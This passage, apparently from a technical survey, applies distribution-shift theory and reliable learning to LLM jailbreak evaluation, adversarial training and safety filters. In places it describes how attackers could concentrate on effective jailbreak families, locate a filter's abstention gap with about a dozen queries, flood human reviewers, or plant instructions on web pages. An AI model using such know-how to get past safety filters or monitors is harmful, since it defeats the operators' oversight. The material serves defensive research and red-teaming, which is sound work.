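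The chi-squared formula also explains why a shift can raise the failure rate more for one system than for another with the same test score. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that for small chi-squared shifts, the worst-case loss rises in proportion to the standard deviation of the loss. If a system failed on 1.25% of the attacks in every family, the standard deviation across families would be zero, and changing the mix of families would not change its overall failure rate. In the running example, the standard deviation is 6.1 percentage points, nearly all of it due to family 4. Publishing failure rates by family therefore gives a deployer much more information about the effect of a shift than publishing only the average.

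### Choosing a system for its worst case

The set of all distributions within a given distance of $P_{\text{eval}}$ is called a ball. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the system whose worst failure rate over a ball $\mathcal{U}$ is lowest:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[h_\theta(x)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for whatever the developer can change. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

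In the running example, fixing families 2 and 3 gives a slightly better test score than fixing family 4. But if attackers can use any family up to ten times as often as the testers did, the worst case is 6.0% after fixing families 2 and 3 and 4.6% after fixing family 4. Fixing family 4 gives the better worst case once $C$ passes about 4.2. So a developer who optimises for the worst case still has to decide how large a shift to prepare for, and can't determine that from the test data.

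### Attacks that nobody tested

An attack that the testers never used has probability zero under $P_{\text{eval}}$, so its density ratio is infinite even if it accounts for only one attack in a million after release. The KL and chi-squared divergences are then infinite too. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that balls defined by such divergences contain no distribution that puts weight where the original has none. A deployer who assumes a finite radius therefore assumes that nobody will invent a new kind of attack, and that assumption fails in the unseen-region counterexample.

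Reversing the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence doesn't help much. The reversed version stays finite when attackers add something new, but Kuhn and colleagues show that it becomes infinite when attackers drop something the testers used. It is therefore infinite for an attacker who sends only family 4, because that attacker has dropped three families.

An infinite ratio can greatly exaggerate the danger. If 0.1% of attacks come from a new family, they raise the failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. A deployer can account for this by treating new attacks separately. If a share $\delta$ of attacks is new and the rest have a density ratio of at most $C$, then

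$$R_{\text{dep}} \le \delta + (1 - \delta) \cdot C \cdot R_{\text{eval}}.$$

With $\delta = 1\%$ and $C = 2$, the limit is 3.5%. Total variation also stays finite when new attacks appear, and Kuhn and colleagues connect it to Huber's contamination model. Both approaches need a figure for how common new attacks will be.

A test set of 1,000 prompts, treated as a distribution, gives zero probability to every other prompt, so almost every prompt that arrives after release is new. Grouping prompts into families avoids this problem, but it assumes that attackers choose prompts within a family roughly as the testers did.

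### Distances that count nearby inputs as similar

Wasserstein distances measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, given a chosen distance between individual inputs. They can be small when the new inputs are close to old ones, even if none are identical. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average movement that turns $P_{\text{eval}}$ into $P_{\text{dep}}$. The ∞-Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$, uses the largest movement instead of the average.

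For the second kind of ball, the worst distribution gives exactly the adversarial risk:

$$\sup_{Q:\, W_\infty(Q,\, P_{\text{eval}}) \le r} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[h(x)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{eval}}}\Big[\sup_{x':\, d(x, x') \le r} h(x')\Big].$$

Kuhn and colleagues prove this under mild technical conditions, and *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states it for classifiers. Every distribution in the ball comes from moving inputs by at most $r$, so none can do more harm than moving every input to its worst neighbour within that distance.

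The equation allows a search for a worst distribution one input at a time, but the search may not find it. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) recasts the problem as finding a single map that sends every input to its worst replacement, and concludes that for nonconvex problems, such as those with neural networks, one can at best find an approximate map. A search that misses the worst distribution underestimates the risk, as Uesato and colleagues found with weak attacks.

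An attacker with a 1-Wasserstein limit has more freedom, since leaving most inputs alone saves up movement for a few large changes. If $h$ never changes by more than $L$ for each unit of distance, then

$$R_{\text{dep}} \le R_{\text{eval}} + L \cdot r.$$

For convex losses on an unbounded space, Kuhn and colleagues show that this is the exact worst case, which attackers approach by moving a smaller and smaller share of the inputs further and further. (A failure probability can't keep rising in this way, so for $h$ the formula is only an upper limit.)

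However, $L$ may be huge. If changing one word can raise the probability of failure from 0 to 1, $L$ is 1 per word, and the bound reaches 100% when attackers change one word per prompt on average. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem for image classifiers by adding random noise to each image before classifying it. The noisy versions of two similar images are hard to tell apart, whatever network is used. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a shift that moves images by an average distance $r$ changes the accuracy by at most $\text{erf}(r / (2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma))$, where erf is the error function. At $r = \sigma/2$ that is about 20 percentage points. The guarantee covers both natural and hostile shifts, and Kumar and colleagues used versions of it for changes in colour, hue and brightness.

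Prompts have no equally natural measure of distance. Translating a request changes every word but keeps the meaning. Kaur measured distances between numerical representations of prompts, using methods that included a form of Wasserstein distance. The distances between two popular attack benchmarks (0.014 to 0.022) were about as large as those from the benchmarks to ordinary user queries (0.014 to 0.020). This suggests that even two sets of attacks can be far apart. But without a value for $L$, nobody can convert such distances into a limit on the failure rate.

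### Shifts that matter to a class of classifiers

Two distributions may differ in ways that make no difference to the classifier in use. In the same year as their impossibility theorems, Ben-David and other colleagues published a bound that takes this into account. Suppose a developer chooses an input filter $f$ from a class $\mathcal{H}$, and a failure means that the filter gives an input the wrong label. Then

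$$R_{\text{dep}}(f) \le R_{\text{eval}}(f) + D_{\mathcal{H}} + \lambda,$$

$$D_{\mathcal{H}} = \sup_{g, g' \in \mathcal{H}} \big| P_{\text{dep}}(g \ne g') - P_{\text{eval}}(g \ne g') \big|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{g \in \mathcal{H}} \big[ R_{\text{eval}}(g) + R_{\text{dep}}(g) \big].$$

$D_{\mathcal{H}}$ is total variation restricted to sets of inputs on which two classifiers in the class disagree. $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the class achieves on the two distributions.

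To see why the bound holds, let $g^*$ be that classifier. In deployment, $f$ can be wrong only where $g^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $D_{\mathcal{H}}$ higher in deployment than in the test. In the test, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the formula.

The bound is useful if both extra terms, $D_{\mathcal{H}}$ and $\lambda$, are small, and together these conditions allow a learner to adapt to new inputs. An operator can estimate $D_{\mathcal{H}}$ from unlabelled traffic after release, but estimating $\lambda$ requires labels.

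Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, argue that bounds of this form can be far too pessimistic. Suppose test inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and deployment inputs from 0 to 1, and the learner has to find the threshold above which inputs are harmful, which is 1/2. Even if $D_{\mathcal{H}}$ compares candidate thresholds only with the correct one, it equals 1/4, so the bound never falls below 25% however much data the learner has. Yet no threshold's error rate in deployment is more than twice its error rate in the test, so if the learner's test error shrinks to zero, its deployment error does too.

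They therefore relate the two errors directly. Let $\mathcal{E}(f)$ be the excess error of a classifier, meaning how much worse it does than the best classifier in the class. A number $\rho > 0$ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant $C_\rho$,

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{dep}}(f)^{\rho} \le C_\rho \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{eval}}(f) \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{H}.$$

In the threshold example, $\rho = 1$ and $C_\rho = 2$. If $C_\rho = 1$ instead, an excess error of 1% in the test allows 10% in deployment when $\rho = 2$ and 32% when $\rho = 4$. The exponent also determines how much data a learner needs. With noise-free labels, the error after training on $n$ examples from the test distribution is roughly $(d/n)^{1/\rho}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. In the earlier example with $d = 100$, if $\rho$ were 2, reaching 1% error would take a million examples instead of 10,000.

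A transfer exponent can be small even when the density ratio is infinite. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the example of test inputs on one sphere and deployment inputs on a larger sphere with the same centre. The two distributions share no inputs, but a classifier that divides space with a flat surface through the centre makes the same share of errors on each, so $\rho = 1$. Likewise, new attacks do no extra damage if the filter treats them like old ones.

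The exponent also depends on the direction of the shift. If testers rarely try inputs near the boundary between harmful and harmless, a misplaced boundary hardly affects the test score but may cause many errors in deployment. If the test concentrates on borderline inputs instead, $\rho$ can be below 1, in which case a learner does better with test data than with the same amount of deployment data. This is a good reason for red teams to look for borderline cases instead of imitating ordinary traffic.

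Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, used an earlier version of the idea that compares how much probability the two distributions give to small regions around each deployment input. Their exponent is 0 if the density ratio has an upper limit, and infinite if some deployment inputs lie in regions the test never covers. A test with a wide range of inputs can prepare a learner for a narrow range in deployment, but not the reverse. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, notes that transfer exponents like these become infinite when inputs can be arbitrarily large, and replaces them with an average that measures how often deployment inputs fall where test inputs are rare.

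A red team's main difficulty is that $\rho$ has to hold for a particular $P_{\text{dep}}$. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that a learner can do nearly as well as possible without estimating $\rho$, but a deployer can't tell from this how large the error will be. Their main results also assume that the best classifier for the test is also best in deployment, and that the class has a finite VC dimension small enough for the available data. These assumptions are reasonable for a simple filter, but much less so for a large language model.

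### Training language models against a ball

Two groups used these ideas in 2026 to train language models to resist jailbreaks. Both built on adversarial training, in which a developer repeatedly attacks a model and trains it to refuse. The attacks save time by changing the numbers that represent words inside the model instead of searching for actual words.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average loss on the training attacks with the highest average loss over a KL ball around their distribution. The worst distribution in the ball multiplies the weight of each attack by a factor proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that attack and $\tau$ depends on the size of the ball. In the running example, with failure rates as losses and a radius of 0.192, this raises family 4 from 1% of the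 training weight to nearly 12%.

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. The largest gains came where the original training had left many weaknesses. On Mistral 7B, reweighting one existing kind of training reduced the average attack success rate from 44% to 21%. On Llama 3 8B, one version reached 0%, but the model then handled only 65% of harmless queries properly. With 40 requests, a single success can move the rate for an attack by 2.5 percentage points, so the smaller improvements are weak evidence. The method only changes the weights of prompts already in the training set, so it can't add a request in a style that the set lacks.

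Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) address that limitation in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They divide the error in adversarial training into two parts. Optimisation error occurs when training fails to find the worst small change to a prompt. Coverage error occurs when the training prompts don't represent the prompts that exist, as when a model learns to refuse a request but answers it when it is rephrased in the past tense. They argue that earlier methods reduced optimisation error but neglected coverage error.

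To improve coverage, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They gave it the opening of a harmful answer and had it write prompts that might have led to it. For each harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best against the target model, and used them for ordinary adversarial training. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful behaviours from another benchmark.

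| Training | Random edits to the prompt | Prompts from a diffusion model | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Small changes only | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| New prompts only | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Both | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Each kind of training left the model open to the attack the other kind addressed, which fits the division into two errors. On Qwen2.5 14B, the five attacks together succeeded 18% of the time with the combined method, compared with at least 75% with earlier methods. The trained models also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Llama's compliance on a test of such requests fell from 66% to 46%, about the same as after training with small changes only.

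The attack behind the 88% and 32% in the middle column generated its prompts in the same way as the training did. The improvement therefore shows that training on one source of prompts protects against new prompts from that source, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that use other sources. In a further experiment, the success rate of this attack fell from 54% to 22% as the training set grew from 1 to 16 prompts per behaviour.

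Hu and colleagues also prove a bound for losses that always lie between $-M$ and $M$. If, for a typical harmful answer, the diffusion model's prompts are within a total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the prompts that really lead to it, then the average loss on generated prompts differs from the true average loss by at most $2M\varepsilon$. The proof applies the total variation bound to each answer and averages the results. For a failure rate, which lies between 0 and 1, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$.

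Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$, and measuring it would be hard because the "real" prompts come from the distribution of all natural language. That distribution also differs from $P_{\text{dep}}$, since attackers will use prompts that are rare in natural language if those work. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts creates another gap, because the theorem covers the diffusion model's full output. So the training results support the method better than the theorem does.

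### What could keep attackers inside a ball

A cap on the density ratio would hold if attackers had no way, or no reason, to concentrate on the families that work. In the running example, very little concentration is enough to exceed such a cap. Suppose most attackers choose families as the testers did, but a share $s$ of attacks comes from people who use only family 4. The density ratio of family 4 reaches 2 when $s$ is 1%, and 10 when $s$ is 9%.

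The effort required might discourage some attackers. Suppose an attacker wants to succeed with the least effort, and every try within a family takes the same effort. An encoded prompt from family 3 works once in 20 tries, while a long conversation from family 4 works about once in 1.7. The conversation is the better choice unless it takes more than about 12 times as much effort as the prompt. It might for a person typing by hand, but software can hold long conversations with little effort from the attacker.

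Limited access could also help, because attackers who can't see the results can't learn which family of attacks works. Somebody who hides an instruction on a web page may never find out whether an AI agent followed it. An operator can also slow attackers' learning by closing accounts after a few suspicious requests. But attackers can practise on a similar public model, or on the same model through another account.

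Attackers' lack of skill offers little protection once they share what they find. If one expert discovers family 4 and publishes a template, everyone else can use it, and the density ratio then depends on how quickly the template spreads.

Unlike the other limits, filters are something the developer controls and can test before release. A filter that rejected everything unlike the tested attacks would remove inputs with an infinite density ratio. Attackers could still use family 4 every time, so the worst case would remain 60%. To limit how often anyone uses family 4, the operator would have to recognise it, and could then block it entirely. The filter is also a classifier, and attackers can look for its mistakes.

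The cap can hold for all attacks taken together without protecting against each attacker. If 1% of attacks come from people who use only family 4, the overall failure rate is about 1.8%, but those people still succeed 60% of the time. When a single success is enough, the deployer needs a limit that holds for the most capable attacker, whose own density ratio for family 4 is 100.

After release, an operator who can sort traffic into families can measure these ratios. If family 4 makes up 8% of attacks, its ratio is 8. The measurement misses attacks that the operator doesn't recognise, and it describes only past attackers.

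## Reliable learning: guarantees for single answers under attack and shift

A bound on the average failure rate holds only while attackers stay within some assumed limit. A reliable learner marks some of its predictions as guaranteed correct and gives no guarantee for the rest. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the correct answers rather than about attackers, so if those assumptions hold, a guaranteed prediction is correct no matter who chose the input.

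### "I don't know" as an answer

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) wanted a program to learn a complicated rule in stages, from a teacher who breaks the rule into simple parts. Their example is the American tax definition of a dependent, which depends on conditions such as whether the person is the taxpayer's child and whether they are under 19 or in college. The program first learns a part such as "under 19 or in college", then uses it to learn the next part. A mistake in an early part would make every later part that relies on it unreliable.

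Their program therefore keeps a list of every candidate rule that fits the examples so far. If all the candidates give the same answer for a person, that answer must be right, because the true rule is on the list. If they disagree, the program outputs "I don't know". In later stages it also discards any training example on which the earlier lists disagree.

Rivest and Sloan call a learner reliable if its program outputs "yes" only when the right answer is yes, and "no" only when it is no. A program that always outputs "I don't know" is reliable in this sense, so they also require usefulness: with high probability, the program outputs "I don't know" on only a small share of inputs.

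The list of candidates is now called the version space. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of rules that the learner considers, and let $V$ be the version space, the rules in $\mathcal{H}$ that label every training example correctly. The agreement region is the set of inputs on which all of $V$ gives the same answer:

$$\text{Agree}(V) = \{x : f(x) = f'(x) \text{ for all } f, f' \in V\}.$$

Suppose a filter gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and requests are harmful above some unknown threshold. The highest-scoring harmless example is at 0.49 and the lowest-scoring harmful one is at 0.51. The threshold could be anywhere between them, so the agreement region is everything outside that gap. The filter can guarantee that a request at 0.40 is harmless and one at 0.60 is harmful, but it can't guarantee either answer for a request at 0.50.

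### The largest region any learner can guarantee

No reliable learner can guarantee answers outside the agreement region. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) prove this by contradiction in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Suppose a learner guarantees its answer at a point $z$ where two rules in $V$ disagree. Both fit all the training data, so, as in the earlier proofs about missing labels, the learner gives the same answer whichever rule is true, and in one of the two cases that answer is wrong. Inside the region, the learner can guarantee its answer because the true rule belongs to $V$ and all rules in $V$ agree.

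El-Yaniv and Wiener call the share of inputs that a learner answers its coverage. For a finite class, they show that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the $n$ training examples, the coverage is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big(|\mathcal{H}| \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

Suppose the rules in a set all agree on at most a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of inputs. The whole set remains in $V$ only if its rules agree on every training example, which has probability at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. There are at most $2^{|\mathcal{H}|}$ such sets, and adding up their probabilities gives the formula.

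With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 5\%$, the coverage is at least 93%, so the learner abstains on at most 7% of inputs. With the same data, a learner that always answers would have an error rate of at most 0.1%, because its bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. Guaranteeing every single answer can therefore require abstaining on far more inputs than an ordinary learner would get wrong, and El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no method can in general reduce the abstention rate by more than a constant factor.

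For infinite classes the coverage can be zero. In the paper's example, the inputs lie on two short arcs that bulge towards each other, and the class contains every straight line that could separate harmful from harmless points. All the lines that fit the data agree inside the polygon spanned by the training points on each arc. These polygons touch the arcs only at the training points, so almost every new input falls outside them, however many examples the learner has. An ordinary learner does well here because straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, so its error rate falls roughly as $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

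Kalai and Kanade (2021) cite this weakness in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* as a reason to use deployment inputs when deciding where to abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues do this in a framework called PQ learning. But the arcs are an unusually bad case. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that linear classifiers achieve guaranteed coverage when the inputs come from a mixture of normal distributions.

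### Four definitions of a successful attack

So far the filter judges the input it receives. An attacker may have altered that input, and then it matters whether the filter should judge the altered version or the original. Balcan, Hanneke, Pukdee and Sharma extended reliable learning to this problem in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*. Let $x$ be the original input, $z$ the altered one, $f$ the filter and $f^*$ the true rule. They compare four definitions of an error, called robust losses:

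- **Constrained adversary:** the attacker may make only changes that leave the true label alone, and the filter errs if $f(z) \ne f^*(z)$.
- **True label:** the attacker may make any change within the permitted distance, and the filter errs if $f(z) \ne f^*(z)$.
- **Stability:** the filter errs if $f(z) \ne f^*(x)$, so it has to recover the label of the original.
- **Incentive-aware adversary:** this is the stability loss, but only people whose original input would get the unfavourable label alter anything.

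The true-label loss suits a filter that decides whether to answer a request. If somebody rewords a question about explosives until it is a harmless question about mining history, the filter should let it through. The stability loss suits a monitor that tries to identify malicious users from their activity. A malicious user who imitates ordinary behaviour is still malicious, even if the imitation is perfect. Such a monitor also fits the incentive-aware loss, because ordinary users have no reason to imitate malicious ones. (Balcan and colleagues use the example of loan applicants, who have no reason to doctor an application that the bank would approve anyway.)

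The choice of loss also affects what a developer can measure. The stability and incentive-aware losses depend on the label of the original input, which the training data contain. The constrained and true-label losses require a label for the altered input, and that input may be unlike anything in the training data. If no permitted change alters the true label, the constrained, true-label and stability losses are the same.

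For each input, the learner outputs an answer and a reliability radius $\eta$. The answer is correct, under the chosen loss, if the attacker moved the input by less than $\eta$. A radius of 0 covers only unaltered inputs, and $-1$ means no guarantee. A guarantee of correctness is stronger than the usual certificates of robustness, such as those from randomized smoothing, which show only that an answer doesn't change. A filter that labels everything harmless could be certified as robust in that sense even though it misses every harmful input.

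Balcan and colleagues find the largest possible radius for every input. Under the constrained and true-label losses, the radius is unlimited throughout the agreement region, because an answer known to be right for $z$ stays right wherever $z$ came from. Under the stability loss, a radius of $\eta$ requires every possible original within distance $\eta$ of $z$ to lie in the agreement region and have the same label as $z$. If one lay in the gap, two rules in $V$ would disagree about its label, and the earlier argument would apply. Under the incentive-aware loss, an unfavourable verdict has an unlimited radius, because nobody disguises a good input as a bad one. A favourable verdict has the same radius as under the stability loss.

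The table applies this to the filter with a gap from 0.49 to 0.51, taking "harmful" as the unfavourable label.

| Loss | Radius at 0.40 (harmless) | Radius at 0.60 (harmful) | Safely reliable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained adversary | unlimited | unlimited | 88% |
| True label | unlimited | unlimited | 88% |
| Stability | 0.09 | 0.09 | 84% |
| Incentive-aware | 0.09 | unlimited | 91% |

The last column accounts for attacks that can remove a guarantee. An attacker who starts at 0.53 can move to 0.50, where the filter has to abstain. Balcan and colleagues define the safely-reliable region as the set of original inputs that keep a radius of at least $\eta_2$ after any attack of strength $\eta_1$. The percentages assume $\eta_1 = 0.05$, $\eta_2 = 0.02$, original inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a true threshold of 0.50. Under the true-label loss, for example, the region contains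 every input more than 0.05 from the gap.

For linear classifiers, Balcan and colleagues prove similar results when the data follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, such as the standard normal. With distances measured in standard deviations, and apart from a term that shrinks as the training set grows, the safely-reliable share is at least $1 - 2\eta_1$ for the true-label loss, $1 - 2(\eta_1 + \eta_2)$ for stability and $1 - (\eta_1 + \eta_2)$ for incentive-aware attackers. If the average input also shifts by $\|\mu\|$ after release, each bound falls by a further $2\|\mu\|$.

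These distances are small when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose a filter works on 4,096 numbers taken from inside a language model, each with standard deviation 1, so a typical input has length 64. If the inputs are normally distributed, an attacker who can move an input by 3, about 5% of its length, can push 99.7% of inputs to the boundary, where no finite training set gives a guarantee.

### Carrying guarantees to a new distribution

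If attackers choose new inputs instead of altering old ones, a guaranteed answer remains correct. The open question is how many of their inputs will get one. Here $P_{\text{eval}}$ is the distribution of the labelled training examples. Let $B(r)$ contain every rule in $\mathcal{H}$ that disagrees with the true rule on at most a share $r$ of $P_{\text{eval}}$, and let $\text{Dis}(B(r))$ be the inputs on which some two of these rules disagree. Balcan and colleagues define a cross-distribution disagreement coefficient:

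$$\Theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r \ge \varepsilon} \frac{P_{\text{dep}}\big(\text{Dis}(B(r))\big)}{r}.$$

It measures how much disagreement attackers can find in deployment among rules that are nearly identical on the training distribution. With at least $\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\big(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\big)$ training examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $c$ a constant, the expected share of deployment inputs with a guaranteed answer is at least

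$$1 - \Theta(\varepsilon) \cdot \varepsilon - \delta.$$

The result holds because, with that many examples, the probability is at least $1 - \delta$ that every rule in $V$ disagrees with the true rule on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of $P_{\text{eval}}$. In that case, all of $V$ lies inside $B(\varepsilon)$, so the rules in $V$ can disagree only where those in $B(\varepsilon)$ do. By the definition of $\Theta$, at most a share $\Theta(\varepsilon) \cdot \varepsilon$ of deployment inputs falls in that region.

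Unlike a cap on the density ratio, this can work when the test and deployment distributions share no inputs. In the filter with an unknown threshold, training scores between 0 and 1 are enough to guarantee that a request scoring 5 is harmful, because every threshold in $V$ classifies it as harmful.

### An attacker near the threshold

Suppose the training scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the true threshold is 1/2, and the deployment scores are spread evenly over a band of width $w$ centred on 1/2. A rule whose threshold is off by $r$ disagrees with the true rule on a share $r$ of the training distribution. The rules in $B(r)$ therefore have thresholds between $1/2 - r$ and $1/2 + r$, and the scores on which they can disagree form a stretch of length $2r$. That stretch contains a share $2r/w$ of the deployment inputs, or all of them once $2r$ reaches $w$. So $\Theta(\varepsilon)$ is $2/w$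 when $\varepsilon$ is below $w/2$, and $1/\varepsilon$ above that.

The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.001$. In this case, 7,600 training examples are enough to make $\delta$ about 0.1%, although the theorem's general formula would require several million if $c$ is about 1. The third column leaves out $\delta$. The last column gives the average share of inputs that get a guarantee with 7,600 examples.

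| Width of band $w$ | $\Theta$ | Bound on guaranteed share | Average guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 2 | 99.8% | 99.97% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 98% | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 80% | 97% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0% | 74% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0% | 17% |

The bound is pessimistic, but both columns fall as the attacker moves closer to the threshold. At $w = 0.001$ the bound gives no guarantee, though on average about three-quarters of the inputs still get a guaranteed answer.

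The theorem also assumes that $P_{\text{dep}}$ doesn't depend on the training sample. An attacker who can see when the filter abstains can find the gap with about a dozen queries, by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain it. If the attacker then sends inputs only from the gap, the filter will abstain on all of them, however much training data it had, but the attacker still can't make a guaranteed answer wrong.

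A shift can also lower $\Theta$. Balcan and colleagues calculate that it falls from 2 to 1 when the developer trains on scores from $-1/2$ to $1/2$, with the threshold at 0, and deployment scores run from $-1$ to 1. The deployment inputs are more spread out, so fewer of them are borderline.

An operator can measure the guaranteed share after release by counting abstentions, without correct labels. Predicting it before release requires $\Theta$, which depends on $P_{\text{dep}}$. But if the system withholds an answer whenever it has no guarantee, an error in that prediction leads to more abstentions, not more harmful answers.

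### When the true rule is outside the class

These guarantees all assume that the true rule belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, and they can fail badly if it doesn't. Suppose requests are harmful if they score above 1/2 or below $-1$, but none scoring below $-1$ appear in training. Every threshold rule that fits the data labels a request at $-3$ harmless, so the filter wrongly guarantees that label. With the same training data, the filter would have abstained if $\mathcal{H}$ had also contained rules with two harmful regions.

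Jailbreaks could exploit this. If a developer's class contains only rules based on suspicious words, and no training example is in code, every rule that fits the data might label a coded request harmless.

When the developer can see that no rule in the class fits the training data perfectly, Balcan and colleagues offer a tolerant version of the learner. It considers every rule with a training error of at most $\nu$ and guarantees an answer only where all of these rules agree. Suppose the learner with evenly spread training scores tolerates an error of 1%. Thresholds from 0.49 to 0.51 then all remain possible, and this gap stays about 0.02 wide however many examples the developer collects. If an attacker's inputs all fall within 0.005 of the true threshold, the learner guarantees none of its answers to them.

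The tolerant guarantee is also weaker, because the answer matches every rule in the class with a low training error, but all of those rules may be wrong about the input. *Agnostic Selective Classification*, by El-Yaniv and Wiener, has a similar goal. Its learner abstains on some inputs and performs as well as the best rule in the class on the rest. The paper bounds the share of abstentions with the ordinary disagreement coefficient, which uses the same distribution for training and deployment. It also notes that the strategy is hard to compute, because it requires finding the rule with the fewest training errors when none is perfect.

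### Neural networks and other flexible classes

A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule, but its agreement region is smaller. Large neural networks can often fit any labels, so their agreement region shrinks to little more than the training examples. Blum and Saless (2024) point out in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* that the definition then becomes vacuous, because for almost every input some rule in the class fits the data and gives the opposite answer.

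They replace the fixed class with a measure of complexity. The learner outputs an answer with a number $c_{\text{high}}$, and guarantees that the answer is correct if the true rule is less complex than $c_{\text{high}}$. For rules on a line, complexity can be the number of switches between harmless and harmful. Suppose the harmless examples are at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the harmful ones are at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and any rule is possible. The simplest rules that fit these examples switch once, and they all label an input at 0.25 harmless. A rule that labels 0.25 harmful has to switch at least three times, to harmful between 0.2 and 0.25, back to harmless by 0.3, and to harmful again by 0.7. So "harmless" is correct if the true rule has fewer than three switches. At 0.5, a rule with one switch can give either label, so the learner abstains.

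Blum and Saless also allow for poisoned training data, where an attacker has added examples that may have false labels. They build on *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022), whose guarantees hold as long as the attacker has corrupted no more than a stated share of the training sample. If one of the six examples above might be mislabeled, the guarantee at 0.25 no longer holds, because the mislabeled example could be the one at 0.3, and a single switch between 0.2 and 0.25 would then fit the rest.

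The complexity limit is still an assumption that the data can't confirm. Another measure treats a rule as more complex the closer its boundary comes to the input being judged. Limiting this measure amounts to assuming that similar inputs have the same label, which is doubtful for prompts.

Computation is also an obstacle. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener need only two checks per input. They test whether a linear rule can fit the training data plus the input labeled harmful, and whether one can still do so with the input labeled harmless. If both are possible, the learner abstains. For other types of classifier, these checks can require retraining for every input. Blum and Saless found faster methods for some special cases, including one that reuses earlier calculations for rules on a line.

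Balcan and colleagues leave efficient methods for neural networks as an open question, but they suggest an approximation. For an input $z$, it searches for a nearby point $z'$ and two classifiers that both fit the training data but label $z'$ differently. Under a condition that linear classifiers satisfy, the distance to the best $z'$ never exceeds the true reliability radius. This holds only if the search finds the best solution, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. If the search misses a nearby disagreement, it can overstate the radius.

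*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* presents a more practical method. According to the abstract, the user sets an acceptable error rate, and a trained network rejects as many inputs as necessary to achieve it with high probability. The paper reports tests on CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard image collections. But the guarantee covers the average error rate over answered inputs, so an attacker who finds one input the network gets wrong can still use it repeatedly.

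### Using the theory in safety evaluation

The theory applies most directly to a small safety classifier, such as a linear filter that takes a language model's internal representation of a request as input. The filter has two labels, and when it abstains, the system can refuse the request or pass it to a person or a slower model. But a useful guarantee would take a lot of data. With 4,096 numbers per request and 4,096 or fewer training examples, a linear rule can almost always fit the training data along with either label for the new request, so the filter would abstain on nearly everything.

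For isotropic log-concave distributions, Balcan and colleagues show that $\Theta$ grows no faster than about $\sqrt{d}\,\ln(d/\varepsilon)$. If we ignore constants and set $d = 4{,}096$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\Theta\varepsilon$ is about 0.97, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 raises the guarantee to about 89%, but reaching that $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of 40 million correctly labelled examples.

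One way to use the same idea that takes less computation is to train several filters on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a warning. If two filters fit the data equally well but disagree about a request, the data don't determine the answer. Agreement doesn't show that the data do determine it, because five filters may agree when a sixth that nobody trained would fit the data equally well and disagree.

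The downside of abstaining depends on the attack. Refusing a doubtful request stops a jailbreak but also turns away honest users with borderline questions. If doubtful requests go to human reviewers, an attacker can flood them. If an AI agent stops whenever a web page looks suspicious, anyone who can edit the page can stop the agent.

A red team judges a finished model instead of training a classifier, but it can treat the model's failures as the unknown rule and each tested prompt as an example labeled "fails" or "holds". Suppose a model's safeguards always fail once a conversation passes a certain length and never fail before that. If they hold at 40 turns and fail at 44, the two tests determine the outcome at every length except 41, 42 and 43. A developer who limits conversations to 40 turns then stops every attacker, whatever prompts they choose.

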